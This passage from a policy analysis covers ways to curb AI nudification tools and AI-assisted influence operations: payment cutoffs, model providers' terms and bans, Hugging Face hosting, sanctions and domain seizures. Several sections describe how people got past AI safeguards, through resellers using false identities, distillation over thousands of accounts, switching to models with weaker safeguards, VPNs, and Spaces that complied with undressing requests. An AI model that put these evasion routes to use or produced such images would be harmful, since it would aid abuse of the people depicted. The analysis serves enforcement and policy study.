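These defences became more professional. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. In 2018 he reported that specialist firms were setting up shell companies and bank accounts for sellers of counterfeits. "Anything you try - they adapt to", he said, according to Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*.

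A regulator enforcing a ban on nudification tools has an advantage over the brand owners, because a site told that its sales are illegal in the buyer's country has to stop selling there. A site that faces a complaint from one actress could block her name and keep selling, much as the software sellers did. An investigator could also identify the site's bank by buying credits as a test, without uploading a photograph. This would pay the operator a few dollars, and it would work only if the site actually accepts cards.

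### What nudification sites accept

For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular sites by hand in July 2024. They went through the sign-up and payment pages but bought nothing.

| Payment method | Sites, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 17 |
| PayPal | 8 |
| Credit cards | 7 |
| Apple Wallet | 3 |
| Patreon | 2 |

Five of the sites accepted only cryptocurrency, so a complaint to Visa could not have affected their payments. Four others gave customers an extra 10–20% off for paying with it. That is close to what a high-risk merchant pays to accept cards, so the owners may have been sharing the saving. The discount also suggests that many customers would otherwise have paid by card or PayPal.

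On the lowest paid plan, an image cost 31 cents on average, and as little as 6 cents. For a purchase that small, paying by card is much more convenient than opening a cryptocurrency account, which often requires proof of identity. A site that could no longer accept cards would probably lose many casual buyers, especially teenagers, but nobody has measured how many.

Five of the 20 sites sold other businesses access to their software, at prices from $20 to $299, some of them monthly. A payment company that cuts off one storefront therefore may not affect the site that supplies its software.

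The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned its 181 sites automatically in March 2026 and detected the payment companies Square on 39 sites, Stripe on about 25 and PayPal on 20. It also detected the names or logos of Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. The institute warns that a logo or a name in the page's code does not prove a site has a working account. Sites may display a familiar logo only to look trustworthy. Only two of the Stripe detections came from Stripe's own software. The figure for Square may be inflated because an image generator's website is quite likely to contain the word "square".

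The scan found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 of the 181 sites, or 13%, compared with 85% in the study by Gibson and colleagues. Many sites generate a new cryptocurrency address for each payment, which an automated scan cannot detect, so the lower figure does not mean that sites have abandoned cryptocurrency. Because the two studies used different methods on different samples, they do not show a move towards cryptocurrency either, only that it was already common in 2024 and still is.

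The institute followed the payment process on 28 of the busier sites. On some, a card-payment button led to an intermediary that settled the payment in cryptocurrency. The customer sees an ordinary Visa checkout, but the customer's bank may see only a cryptocurrency purchase. Anyone complaining about a nudification site would then have to persuade the intermediary, which may have thousands of lawful clients, to stop serving that site.

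At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy inside the messaging app Telegram through Apple's or Google's payment systems. Many nudification bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple and Google therefore handle money for tools that their store rules forbid, although they see only a customer buying Stars. Telegram knows which bot received the Stars, so a regulator would do better to press Telegram, and to approach Apple and Google about Telegram's overall conduct.

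One site with more than a million visits a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and also used "dealers", people who received customers' money in personal accounts on services such as Venmo, Cash App and Revolut and passed it on. The site recruited them through a public form that advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Payment companies can close such accounts, but the site can replace a dealer more easily than it could replace a bank. The site's use of dealers despite the costs and risks suggests that many customers still want to pay with ordinary money.

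Cutting off payments cannot stop people who make the images on their own computers, because they can do it without paying anyone. The institute found free guides and software for this circulating on 4chan and technical forums.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models, including small add-on files that teach a general model to reproduce a particular person. In May 2025 it banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited both pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

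It is hard to separate the effect of payment companies from that of the law, because the Take It Down Act became law in the same week. Civitai had already tightened its rules several times under pressure from payment companies, which suggests that this pressure mattered, but a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to blame someone else for an unpopular rule.

Civitai lost its card payments despite the ban, because its card processor objected to the site allowing any explicit AI-generated material, and Civitai would not give that up. The company urged customers to buy credits before the cut-off and turned to cryptocurrency and other payment methods. The processor was demanding more than any of the new laws did, since explicit pictures of invented adults remained legal.

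By July 2025, users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. MIT Technology Review found in January 2026 that old requests for deepfakes were still on Civitai, along with some of the models that users had made to fulfil them. The ban probably made such models harder for beginners to find, but it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

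### Lawful content and decisions without a hearing

The Civitai case raises the most serious objection to payment pressure, which is that private companies end up deciding what people may publish, without a hearing and often without giving reasons. A merchant that loses its account may also be added to Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, which other banks check. An entry normally lasts five years, and usually only the bank that made it can remove it.

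Pornhub is the best-known example of how quickly and broadly a payment cutoff can affect a site's content. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there after The New York Times described videos of child abuse and rape on the site. Within days, Pornhub removed every video from unverified users, most of its collection. No regulator had achieved anything comparable. The deleted videos included abuse that victims had been trying for years to get taken down, but also a lot of lawful material.

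The 2025 dispute over video games was about mostly lawful content. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. In July, Steam, the largest store for computer games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of games. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, and thousands of creators lost sales whether or not the complaint concerned their games.

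Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, answered that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly, and that the intermediaries had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage the network's reputation. Visa similarly says that its general policy is to process legal transactions and that it does not moderate what merchants sell. However, it says it requires extra safeguards from banks whose merchants run a higher risk of illegal activity (Visa).

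Both accounts can be true. A network can allow every lawful sale and still make adult content so risky for banks that they demand its removal. The bank blames the network's rules, the network points out that it never asked for the removal, and the creator has nobody to appeal to. The store has little reason to resist, since Valve, for example, could lose all its card sales by defending a few hundred games that earn it very little.

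This objection is weaker for a site that sells only nudification. If the tool is illegal in the buyer's country, closing the account removes little that the law protects there. The objection is much stronger for general image generators and sites like Civitai, where lawful and unlawful uses share one account. A regulator can limit the damage by naming the product, the law and the country in its complaint, and by asking the bank to let the merchant fix the problem first. This would take longer, and a dishonest merchant could use the time to open another account.

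The other common objection, that anonymous operators will switch payment methods, is partly right. Most of the pharmacies in the 2012 study found another bank, and cryptocurrency is far easier to use now. But the seller loses time, reserves and customers with each change, and repeated pressure can make the business not worth running, as it did for the software sellers.

### Legal duties on payment companies

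Most of this pressure still depends on contracts. In August 2025, 47 American state attorneys general wrote to payment companies and urged, but did not order, them to cut off sellers of tools for making sexual deepfakes.

California's 2025 amendments go further. A company that provides a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running is presumed to be breaking the law if it continues for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. The rule could apply to payment processors as well as hosts. It gives a company a strong reason to drop the site and sets a clear point after which the company can no longer claim it didn't know.

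The Institute for Strategic Dialogue thinks it is unclear whether a service restriction order under Britain's Online Safety Act could cover cryptocurrency companies. It suggests that the Financial Conduct Authority could take nudification sites into account in the rules it is preparing for those companies. If the intermediaries behind the "pay by card" buttons need a licence to operate, a regulator can use that licence to put pressure on them.

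Some American politicians want to impose the opposite duty. The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would penalise card networks and banks that refuse lawful customers for political or reputational reasons. An executive order in August 2025 told federal regulators to act against similar refusals by banks. Neither measure protects illegal sales. But if a tool is banned in the EU and lawful in some American states, a network that cut off its seller everywhere after a European complaint could face a claim in the United States under such a law. Refusing only European cards would avoid that problem, and the seller could still do business with everyone else.

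## Using the terms of AI model providers

Many AI services do not run their own model. They send each request to a model developer's servers through an API, a connection between two companies' software, and pay for what they use. The developer can suspend a service's account. Unlike the loss of card payments, this stops the service from making images until it finds another model.

### How a domestic rule reaches foreign customers

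Suppose Marigold, the invented image generator in Uruguay, uses a model from a California developer with a subsidiary in Ireland. France cannot easily collect a fine from Marigold, but European authorities can collect one from the developer. The developer protects itself by prohibiting the banned images in its terms and suspending customers who make them. If Marigold is suspended, it loses the model for all its users, including those in countries without the ban.

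Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must obey the laws that apply to their use of its models. They and their users must also follow Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported regions. Anthropic may suspend a customer if a single user breaks these rules, and it accepts no liability for the business the customer loses. Changes to the terms normally take effect after 30 days, but those that respond to a new law do so as soon as Anthropic posts them. A new AI content rule could therefore become part of contracts around the world within a day.

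Some customers pass the terms on to their own customers. The software company Knack (2026) attaches policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to its AI features, so a business that builds an app with Knack may have to follow rules written by companies it has never dealt with.

A contract can also prohibit things that are legal where the customer operates. But under Anthropic's terms, the company "may" suspend a customer and doesn't have to, and the terms give victims and regulators no right to demand a suspension. A regulator's influence therefore depends on what it can do to the developer.

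An American order in June 2026 had this kind of indirect effect, although it concerned export controls rather than content. In response, Anthropic suspended access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows depended on either model. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

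### What the terms prohibit

The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, Google's policy on prohibited uses of December 2024, and the business terms of both companies.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | No coordinated fake accounts or disinformation | No scams, impersonation or election interference | No impersonation, or passing off AI output as human work, in order to deceive |
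| Sexual imagery | No sexually explicit content | No sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content | No non-consensual intimate imagery or pornography |
| Countries | Supported regions only, with a further limit on ownership | Supported countries only, which exclude China and Russia | Listed regions only for its Gemini API |
| Resale | Only with Anthropic's approval | No sale or transfer of access keys without consent | No resale without authorisation |

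All three companies prohibit fake nudes of real people, so their terms already cover what the EU ban on nudification tools forbids. The terms apply wherever the victim lives, so they can help a woman whose picture someone abroad has altered, if the developer finds out.

Anthropic barred customers in China, but until September 2025 Chinese companies could still use its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever they operate. An executive put the cost to Anthropic in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to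 Chinese firms* (2025).

No AI content rule required this limit on access, which applies regardless of how a customer behaves. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent loses access even if it only uses the model to summarise invoices.

A customer who thinks a suspension is wrong has little recourse. Under Anthropic's terms, the two sides first try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days, then go to arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco. The terms generally exclude liability for lost profits. WDBO, an American radio station, quotes a criticism that AI companies make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. This criticism is stronger when a provider suspends a lawful business than when it closes an account used to make fake nudes.

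### What providers say they have enforced

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. The reports cover only what each company detected and chose to publish, so they cannot show how common misuse is or which country is responsible for most of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical.

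The 2025 reports already covered many countries. Four of the ten cases in the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) probably originated in China. Others came from Cambodia and apparently the Philippines, and some had possible links to Russia and Iran. In spring 2025, Anthropic reported on a commercial influence operation that used its model Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share real people's posts (Anthropic). The operation ran more than 100 fake accounts and reached tens of thousands of real ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

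The companies often rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. A rating of 1 means that the operation stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts, 4 means that it reached mainstream media, and 6 is the highest rating.

Between February and October 2026, OpenAI published four reports on influence operations: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The table gives examples from these and from Anthropic's September report.

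| Report | Likely origin | What the accounts did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Russia | Wrote articles and posts about African politics | 4 |
| OpenAI, February | Russia | Wrote posts and comments for networks on X and Telegram | 3 |
| OpenAI, June | China | Made comments and cartoons about American technology policy | 1 |
| OpenAI, August | Russia | Promoted a supposed research institute | 3 |
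| OpenAI, October | Russia | Wrote internal reports, fake leaked documents and audio scripts | 5 |
| OpenAI, October | Iran | Edited articles by invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles published |
| Anthropic, September | France (an advertising agency) | Wrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Anthropic, September | Turkey (a technology company) | Built voter targeting and managed about 1,000 fake accounts for use in Malaysia | 2 |
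| Anthropic, September | United Arab Emirates | Wrote testimony and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Anthropic, September | Kenya | Wrote political posts in batches of 50 | 1 |

*OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the rating of 5 and that OpenAI had not previously disrupted an operation at that level. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of that operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. One outlet that carried the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

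The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much activity a provider has disrupted. The French agency used a single Claude account, but its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure covers hacking, not AI content.

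Low reach is also hard to interpret. Anthropic points out that it can see an operation while someone is still building it, and that it banned several before they found an audience, but some of these might have failed anyway. A Russian user in OpenAI's February report used one prompt to produce seven posts for X, and six different accounts published one each. The most viewed post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. An operator who already has a large audience could probably do without ChatGPT more easily than a newcomer.

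AI was often only a small part of an operation. The Russian operation that promoted a supposed research institute used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Banning the ChatGPT accounts removed a convenient way to advertise the site but left the site running.

### Getting around regional limits

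OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, yet users in both countries reached ChatGPT through VPNs, as did the Iranian accounts. A regional limit keeps out ordinary customers and inconveniences others, but it does not stop a determined operator.

Resellers are a larger problem. Anthropic describes services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment details, then sell access to people in unsupported countries. When Anthropic suspects resale or access from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban the accounts of users who do not provide it.

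Anthropic's best-documented evidence of evasion concerns Chinese AI companies that it accuses of using Claude's answers to train their own models. In 2026 it accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. The ownership limit could also affect Alibaba, according to The Decoder, a German AI news site.

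Another Chinese company, Zhipu, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in publicising their conduct. Even so, the cases suggest that stricter safeguards on one model can push misuse towards models with weaker safeguards, including those from the same provider.

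Few people who make illegal content have Alibaba's resources. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague is unlikely to assemble thousands of accounts, though he could buy access from someone who has done so.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Suspending an account is less useful when the account belongs to an innocent customer. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. Microsoft accused the group, which it calls Storm-2139, of stealing customers' credentials for its Azure OpenAI Service and selling access. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other abusive material, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*.

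Microsoft's terms prohibited such images, so it had grounds to cut off whoever was making them. But if it cancelled one set of stolen credentials, the group could look for another. Microsoft therefore also relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers, and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the group's business. The seizure did not require anyone abroad to cooperate.

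Microsoft later said that the seizure had disrupted the service and that members had begun to blame one another, some by writing to its lawyers. By February 2025 it had identified four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and named them in the amended complaint. There appears to be no public record of a final judgment. Most of the evidence that the action worked comes from Microsoft, and it is unclear how many of the group's customers found another supplier.

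The case shows an advantage that a model provider has over a regulator. As the victim of the alleged intrusion, Microsoft could sue in its own country and act against property there, without asking a foreign court to enforce a fine. But this works only if the operator has broken into something, which someone who downloads a free model has not done.

### Open-weight models and the sites that host them

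Mantzarlis's December 2026 test of ten nudification sites found that at least two sent users' photos to a model the sites labelled Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba (Mantzarlis). If the label is correct, Alibaba may have no account to suspend.

Other companies may still be able to cut off a site. A site with many visitors needs a lot of computing power and may rent it. If it uses a cloud company's ready-made version of the model, that company can suspend it just as OpenAI could. If it rents only the computers, the host can close the account but may not know what the customer's software produces. Only an operator with its own hardware avoids these suppliers.

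Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that received thousands of Civitai's banned files, also lets people run models in their browser through applications called Spaces. In 2026 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces with one plain request to undress a woman. Seven complied, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse this kind of request. Hugging Face's rules prohibit non-consensual sexual imagery, but only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited moderated their output.

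AI Forensics then published its own Space, which recorded people's requests but produced no images. It received more than 1,000 requests in a week. Nearly three-quarters were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress the person in an uploaded photo, which implies at least 600 such requests. Almost 7% of the sexual requests targeted a child. Data from one week on one Space cannot establish how people use Hugging Face as a whole, but AI Forensics had not advertised the tool for adult use.

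Defenders of open-source software argue that a site that stores models is not a nudification service, and that holding it responsible for what its users do would also threaten the code-sharing site GitHub and every cloud company. They think the duty should fall to the model's developer and the law. This argument is stronger for a file that people download than for a Space, because Hugging Face provides the page where the Space runs and can switch the Space off, but cannot delete a file from a user's computer.

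Hugging Face could therefore require a filter on every public image-editing Space and test the popular Spaces with pictures of invented people. For downloads, it could remove models that exist only to undress people, block copies of files it has already removed, and make users identify themselves before downloading some general image editors. Like Civitai's ban, these steps would mainly hinder beginners. Hugging Face has offices in New York and Paris, so regulators can reach it far more easily than they can reach the anonymous people who upload the files.

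Licences are a weaker tool. Alibaba released its Qwen image editor under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use the model for. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion, another open-weight image model, prohibited illegal uses and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same restrictions. A developer can cite these terms when asking a host to take down an abusive version, and a company with a reputation to protect will probably obey the restrictions. An anonymous site owner has little reason to, and the developer would have to find the owner before suing. Such a licence could also be harder to enforce because it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

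### Whether bans stop misuse or move it

OpenAI's February 2026 report provides the clearest evidence that a refusal can fail to stop an operation. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal therefore delayed the operation by about two weeks at most. The user's wider work relied partly on copies of DeepSeek and Qwen running on local computers.

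The campaign attracted very little attention, but it is hard to credit the refusal for that, because the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Other operators use several providers at once, which the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports as a growing pattern. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed and that later returned, making videos with other companies' tools. Anthropic found the Kenyan account after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on ChatGPT. Such warnings make it harder to move between the large American providers, but they cannot stop someone from switching to a model on their own computer.

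However, the Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT even though they could have used Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI does not know why. If the operators found ChatGPT better or more convenient, losing access would have hindered them somewhat. They may also have used it out of habit.

An outside researcher could look for different signs after a ban:

| Effect of the ban | What should happen afterwards |
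|---|---|
| It stops the activity | The output ends on every platform and does not return under another name |
| It raises the cost | The operator publishes less, makes more mistakes or pays resellers more |
| It moves the activity | The output continues at a similar volume, and another provider finds the same operator |

Distinguishing between these effects would require the date of each ban and a record of the operator's output for months before and after it. Comparable operations that were not banned would help show what would have happened without a ban. Providers often warn social media companies when they ban someone, so posts may fall because the operator lost its social media accounts, not because it lost the model. The best cases to study would be operators that kept their social media accounts. Providers have the ban dates and could share them with researchers without publishing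 the users' names.

Nudification sites have less to lose from a ban than influence operations, because the main commercial models already refuse to generate the images these sites offer. If a site did rely on a commercial model, lost access, and went offline for a week to install an open-weight one, it would lose about 2% of its yearly income, compared with the 17% that the site in the earlier illustration would lose by leaving the EU. After the switch, no model developer could cut it off again.

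## Sanctions, seizures and the record of influence operations

An influence operation usually sells nothing, so cutting off its card payments achieves little, and an operator who loses an AI account can switch to another company's model. Governments have therefore relied on sanctions, which freeze the assets of the people and firms behind an operation and forbid others to deal with them. American prosecutors have also seized web addresses and charged individuals, and in 2026 they used both methods against people who publish sexual deepfakes.

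### How a designation works

A government can sanction someone without charging them with a crime, as long as its sanctions law provides a ground. In December 2024 the United States sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank, partly under an executive order against foreign interference in elections. The order covers people who take part in such interference, sponsor it or conceal it, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. The Treasury can also sanction an organisation that belongs to, or acts for, someone already under sanctions, and it used that ground too because CGE worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

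The EU has had a sanctions regime for Russian "hybrid" activities since October 2024. It covers people involved in Russian government actions that undermine the security, stability or independence of the EU, its members or other countries, according to *Russian hybrid threats* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In Britain a minister needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a person is involved in such activity to sanction them, according to the foreign ministry's *Sanctions Notice* (FCDO, May 2026), which gives the reasons for each listing.

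These grounds concern hostile acts by a foreign state, whether or not those acts involve AI. A government could not use them against someone merely for making deepfakes or leaving off a label.

An American listing has these effects:

1. Anyone in the United States, and any American elsewhere, who holds the target's property must freeze it and report it to the Treasury.
2. The freeze extends to companies that listed people own by half or more, even if the list does not name them.
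3. Americans may not pay the target, accept its money or supply it with goods or services, unless the Treasury grants a licence.
4. The ban includes transactions that only pass through the United States.
5. Foreigners who cause an American to break the rules, or help the target evade them, risk penalties. Banks that deal with the target may end up on the list themselves.

Suppose the US Treasury had grounds to put the owner of Marigold, the hypothetical image generator, on its sanctions list, and did so. A dollar payment from Marigold's bank in Uruguay to its server company in Kenya would probably go through a bank in New York, which would have to block it. The Kenyan company might then drop Marigold to protect its own access to dollars.

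An EU listing freezes the target's assets and bars EU citizens and companies from providing it with funds or economic resources, according to Agence Europe's *EU adopts sanctions against two entities responsible for Russia’s hybrid activities* (2026). British listings usually add a travel ban and a ban on acting as a company director.

A propagandist in Moscow who is paid in roubles may own nothing that a Western government can freeze. Sanctioning that person mostly creates duties for others, such as the bank that moves the money, the company that hosts the website and the platform that sells the advertising. Many of these businesses have assets in the country that imposed the sanctions, so its government can penalise them for a breach.

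However, those companies can refuse a listed customer only if they recognise it. The Treasury can fine an American company that did not know who its customer was, which gives the company a reason to check. The EU's rules generally excuse a company that did not know and had no reasonable cause to suspect, so an operator's use of false names can give its suppliers a defence.

### Domain seizures and criminal charges

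| | Designation | Domain seizure | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government | A judge, at a prosecutor's request | A prosecutor or grand jury, then a court |
| What must be shown | A ground in sanctions law, often only suspicion | Probable cause that someone used the address for a crime | Probable cause to charge, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
| What it affects | The target's assets and business dealings | The web address | The person's liberty |
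| Where it works | Wherever people or banks fear the sanctioning state | Worldwide, if the registry is within reach | Wherever police can arrest the person |
| What the operator keeps | Staff, content and friendly suppliers | The server and its files | The website, unless police also seize it |

An American judge can have a .com address redirected even if its owner and server are abroad, because Verisign, the company that runs the .com registry, is in Virginia. An owner can avoid this by switching to an ending whose registry is in another country, but loses visitors who know the old address.

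In June 2026 the Justice Department seized two .com domains used to publish sexual deepfakes of actresses, journalists, politicians and royalty. It was the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act, according to the department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. To issue the warrant, a judge had to find probable cause that the sites were violating the Act's criminal provisions. Those provisions forbid publishing a sexual forgery of an identifiable adult without consent if it is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intends or causes harm.

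Italian police had told the Americans about the site. The American investigators gathered evidence and passed it to France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. French police then opened their own investigation, arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency. The American warrant took away only the site's addresses. A regulator trying to collect a fine abroad rarely gets as much help as the Americans did, which they got partly because publishing the images was a crime in both countries.

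The size of the site is uncertain, and the two official figures are for images and videos, not visitors. Prosecutors in New Jersey counted hundreds of thousands, but TechSpot noticed that the Justice Department elsewhere mentioned only thousands.

Prosecutors can also charge a publisher without seizing a site. About a year after the Act became law, they filed criminal complaints in Brooklyn against two people accused of posting thousands of sexual deepfakes. According to the US Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the victims included celebrities and people the defendants knew personally. A complaint is an early accusation by an investigator, and a grand jury must normally indict the defendant before a serious federal case goes to trial.

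These cases concern people who publish images. A nudification site that sends each image only to the customer who ordered it might not be publishing anything, so prosecutors would have more trouble using the Act to seize its web address.

The same method works against states, but only on their websites. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations* describes the seizure of four web addresses that Iran's intelligence ministry used for hacking and intimidation. Prosecutors had no realistic prospect of arresting the ministry's staff in Tehran. Two of the four addresses contained the same brand name, which suggests that the operators already kept more than one address for the same project.

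### Listings that involve AI

The US listing of CGE remains the clearest case of sanctions over AI-generated content. According to the US Treasury, CGE's staff used generative AI to write false stories about the 2024 US election and spread them across at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets. Several sites carried the same story so they seemed to confirm one another. CGE also manipulated a video to support baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

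CGE ran its AI tools on a server it had built itself because foreign hosting companies would have blocked them. The GRU paid for the server and websites and contributed to the rent of the apartment that housed the server. This suggests that pressure on hosts had already made the operation somewhat more expensive and difficult before any government sanctioned it. Running its own server also left CGE with fewer suppliers that sanctions could affect. Its helpers in the United States, who also received GRU money, were probably the most exposed because American police could arrest them.

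On the same day the Treasury listed an Iranian organisation for planning influence operations, but did not accuse it of using AI.

Britain sanctioned CGE and its founder, Aleksandr Dugin, in December 2025, a year after the American sanctions. It also sanctioned Rybar, a Russian media company that uses "AI-driven content" and fake investigations to respond quickly to events, according to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026). Britain, the EU and their partners sanctioned many others in 2026.

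| Date in 2026 | Authority | Main listings over information operations |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | EU | Euromore, a news site, and Pravfond, a Russian state foundation that finances propaganda |
| 11 May | UK | 56 people and organisations, including 49 employees of the Social Design Agency |
| 13 July | UK | Ten affiliates of Rybar |
| 1 October | UK | Seven people, four of them Georgian |
| 16 November | EU | The Social Design Agency, 24 of its staff and six commentators |

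The FCDO announced the Rybar listings on the same day as a wider package of sanctions against 24 people and organisations. The Straits Times' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026) describes that package as a response to cyber and hybrid attacks. The FCDO's *New UK sanctions target Kremlin war chest, propagandists and torturers* (2026) is the source for the October listings.

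AI plays a small part in most of the official reasons for sanctions and seizures. The British government accuses the networks run by groups like the Social Design Agency of using deepfakes, but also counterfeit documents, cloned news sites and ordinary fake accounts, which even a perfect ban on deepfakes would not have stopped.

Unlike anonymous fake accounts, commentators are identifiable people, and the EU can freeze their assets without a criminal conviction. One of the six people on its November list is Chay Bowes, an Irish correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The EU accuses him of amplifying Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation network, according to *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026). An EU citizen with a bank account at home can lose far more from a listing than a programmer in Moscow, and he can challenge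 it in the EU's courts only after the freeze has begun. Governments have a stronger case for listing people who are paid to run a covert network than for listing people who openly repeat its claims.

### Doppelganger and the Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow company that works for the Russian Presidential Administration. Since 2022 it has run Doppelganger, an operation that copies the websites of real news outlets and fills the copies with false articles, mostly to weaken support for Ukraine. Governments have acted against it unusually often.

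| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Doppelganger begins; researchers and Meta report on it |
| July 2023 | The EU lists the SDA over the war in Ukraine |
| March 2024 | The United States lists it |
| September 2024 | The United States seizes web addresses linked to its attempts to influence the presidential election |
| October 2024 | Britain lists it, together with some of its leaders |
| July 2025 | The United States lists Aeza, a Russian company that hosted Doppelganger |
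| November 2025 | Britain lists Aeza |
| May 2026 | Britain lists 49 more SDA employees and a new organisation that the SDA works through |
| November 2026 | The EU lists the SDA again, under its regime for hybrid activities |

*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) gives the dates of the early sanctions. When first sanctioning the agency, Britain accused it of trying to start protests against Ukraine in several European countries (UK government, *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors*).

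In May 2026 Britain accused the agency of still planning campaigns in Armenia, including an attempt to bring pro-Russian politicians to power. The new organisation on the British list, Caspian 2030, was meant to interfere in former Soviet countries. The UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions* says the 49 employees include writers, translators and video makers.

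Listing junior staff makes sense if the aim is to make the agency a less attractive employer. A translator may care about holidays in Italy or a future job with a Western company, even if the agency's directors do not. Nobody has published evidence that staff have left or that the agency must now pay more to recruit.

The EU's second listing has less immediate effect than it appears to. Britain had already listed 22 of the 24 employees, and any European assets the agency had were frozen in 2023. But the new regime adds the power to ban transactions involving physical infrastructure such as servers and network equipment (Martin). The Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) also covers the separate listing of a group for cyberattacks that had relied on a host the EU sanctioned in 2025.

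The Council says the Presidential Administration funds, directs and supervises the agency's projects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026). The Council also alleges that major operations need approval from Sergey Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official. If so, a campaign ends when Kiriyenko no longer supports it, and European prosecutors have little influence over his decision.

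### Advertisements that Meta accepted after the sanctions

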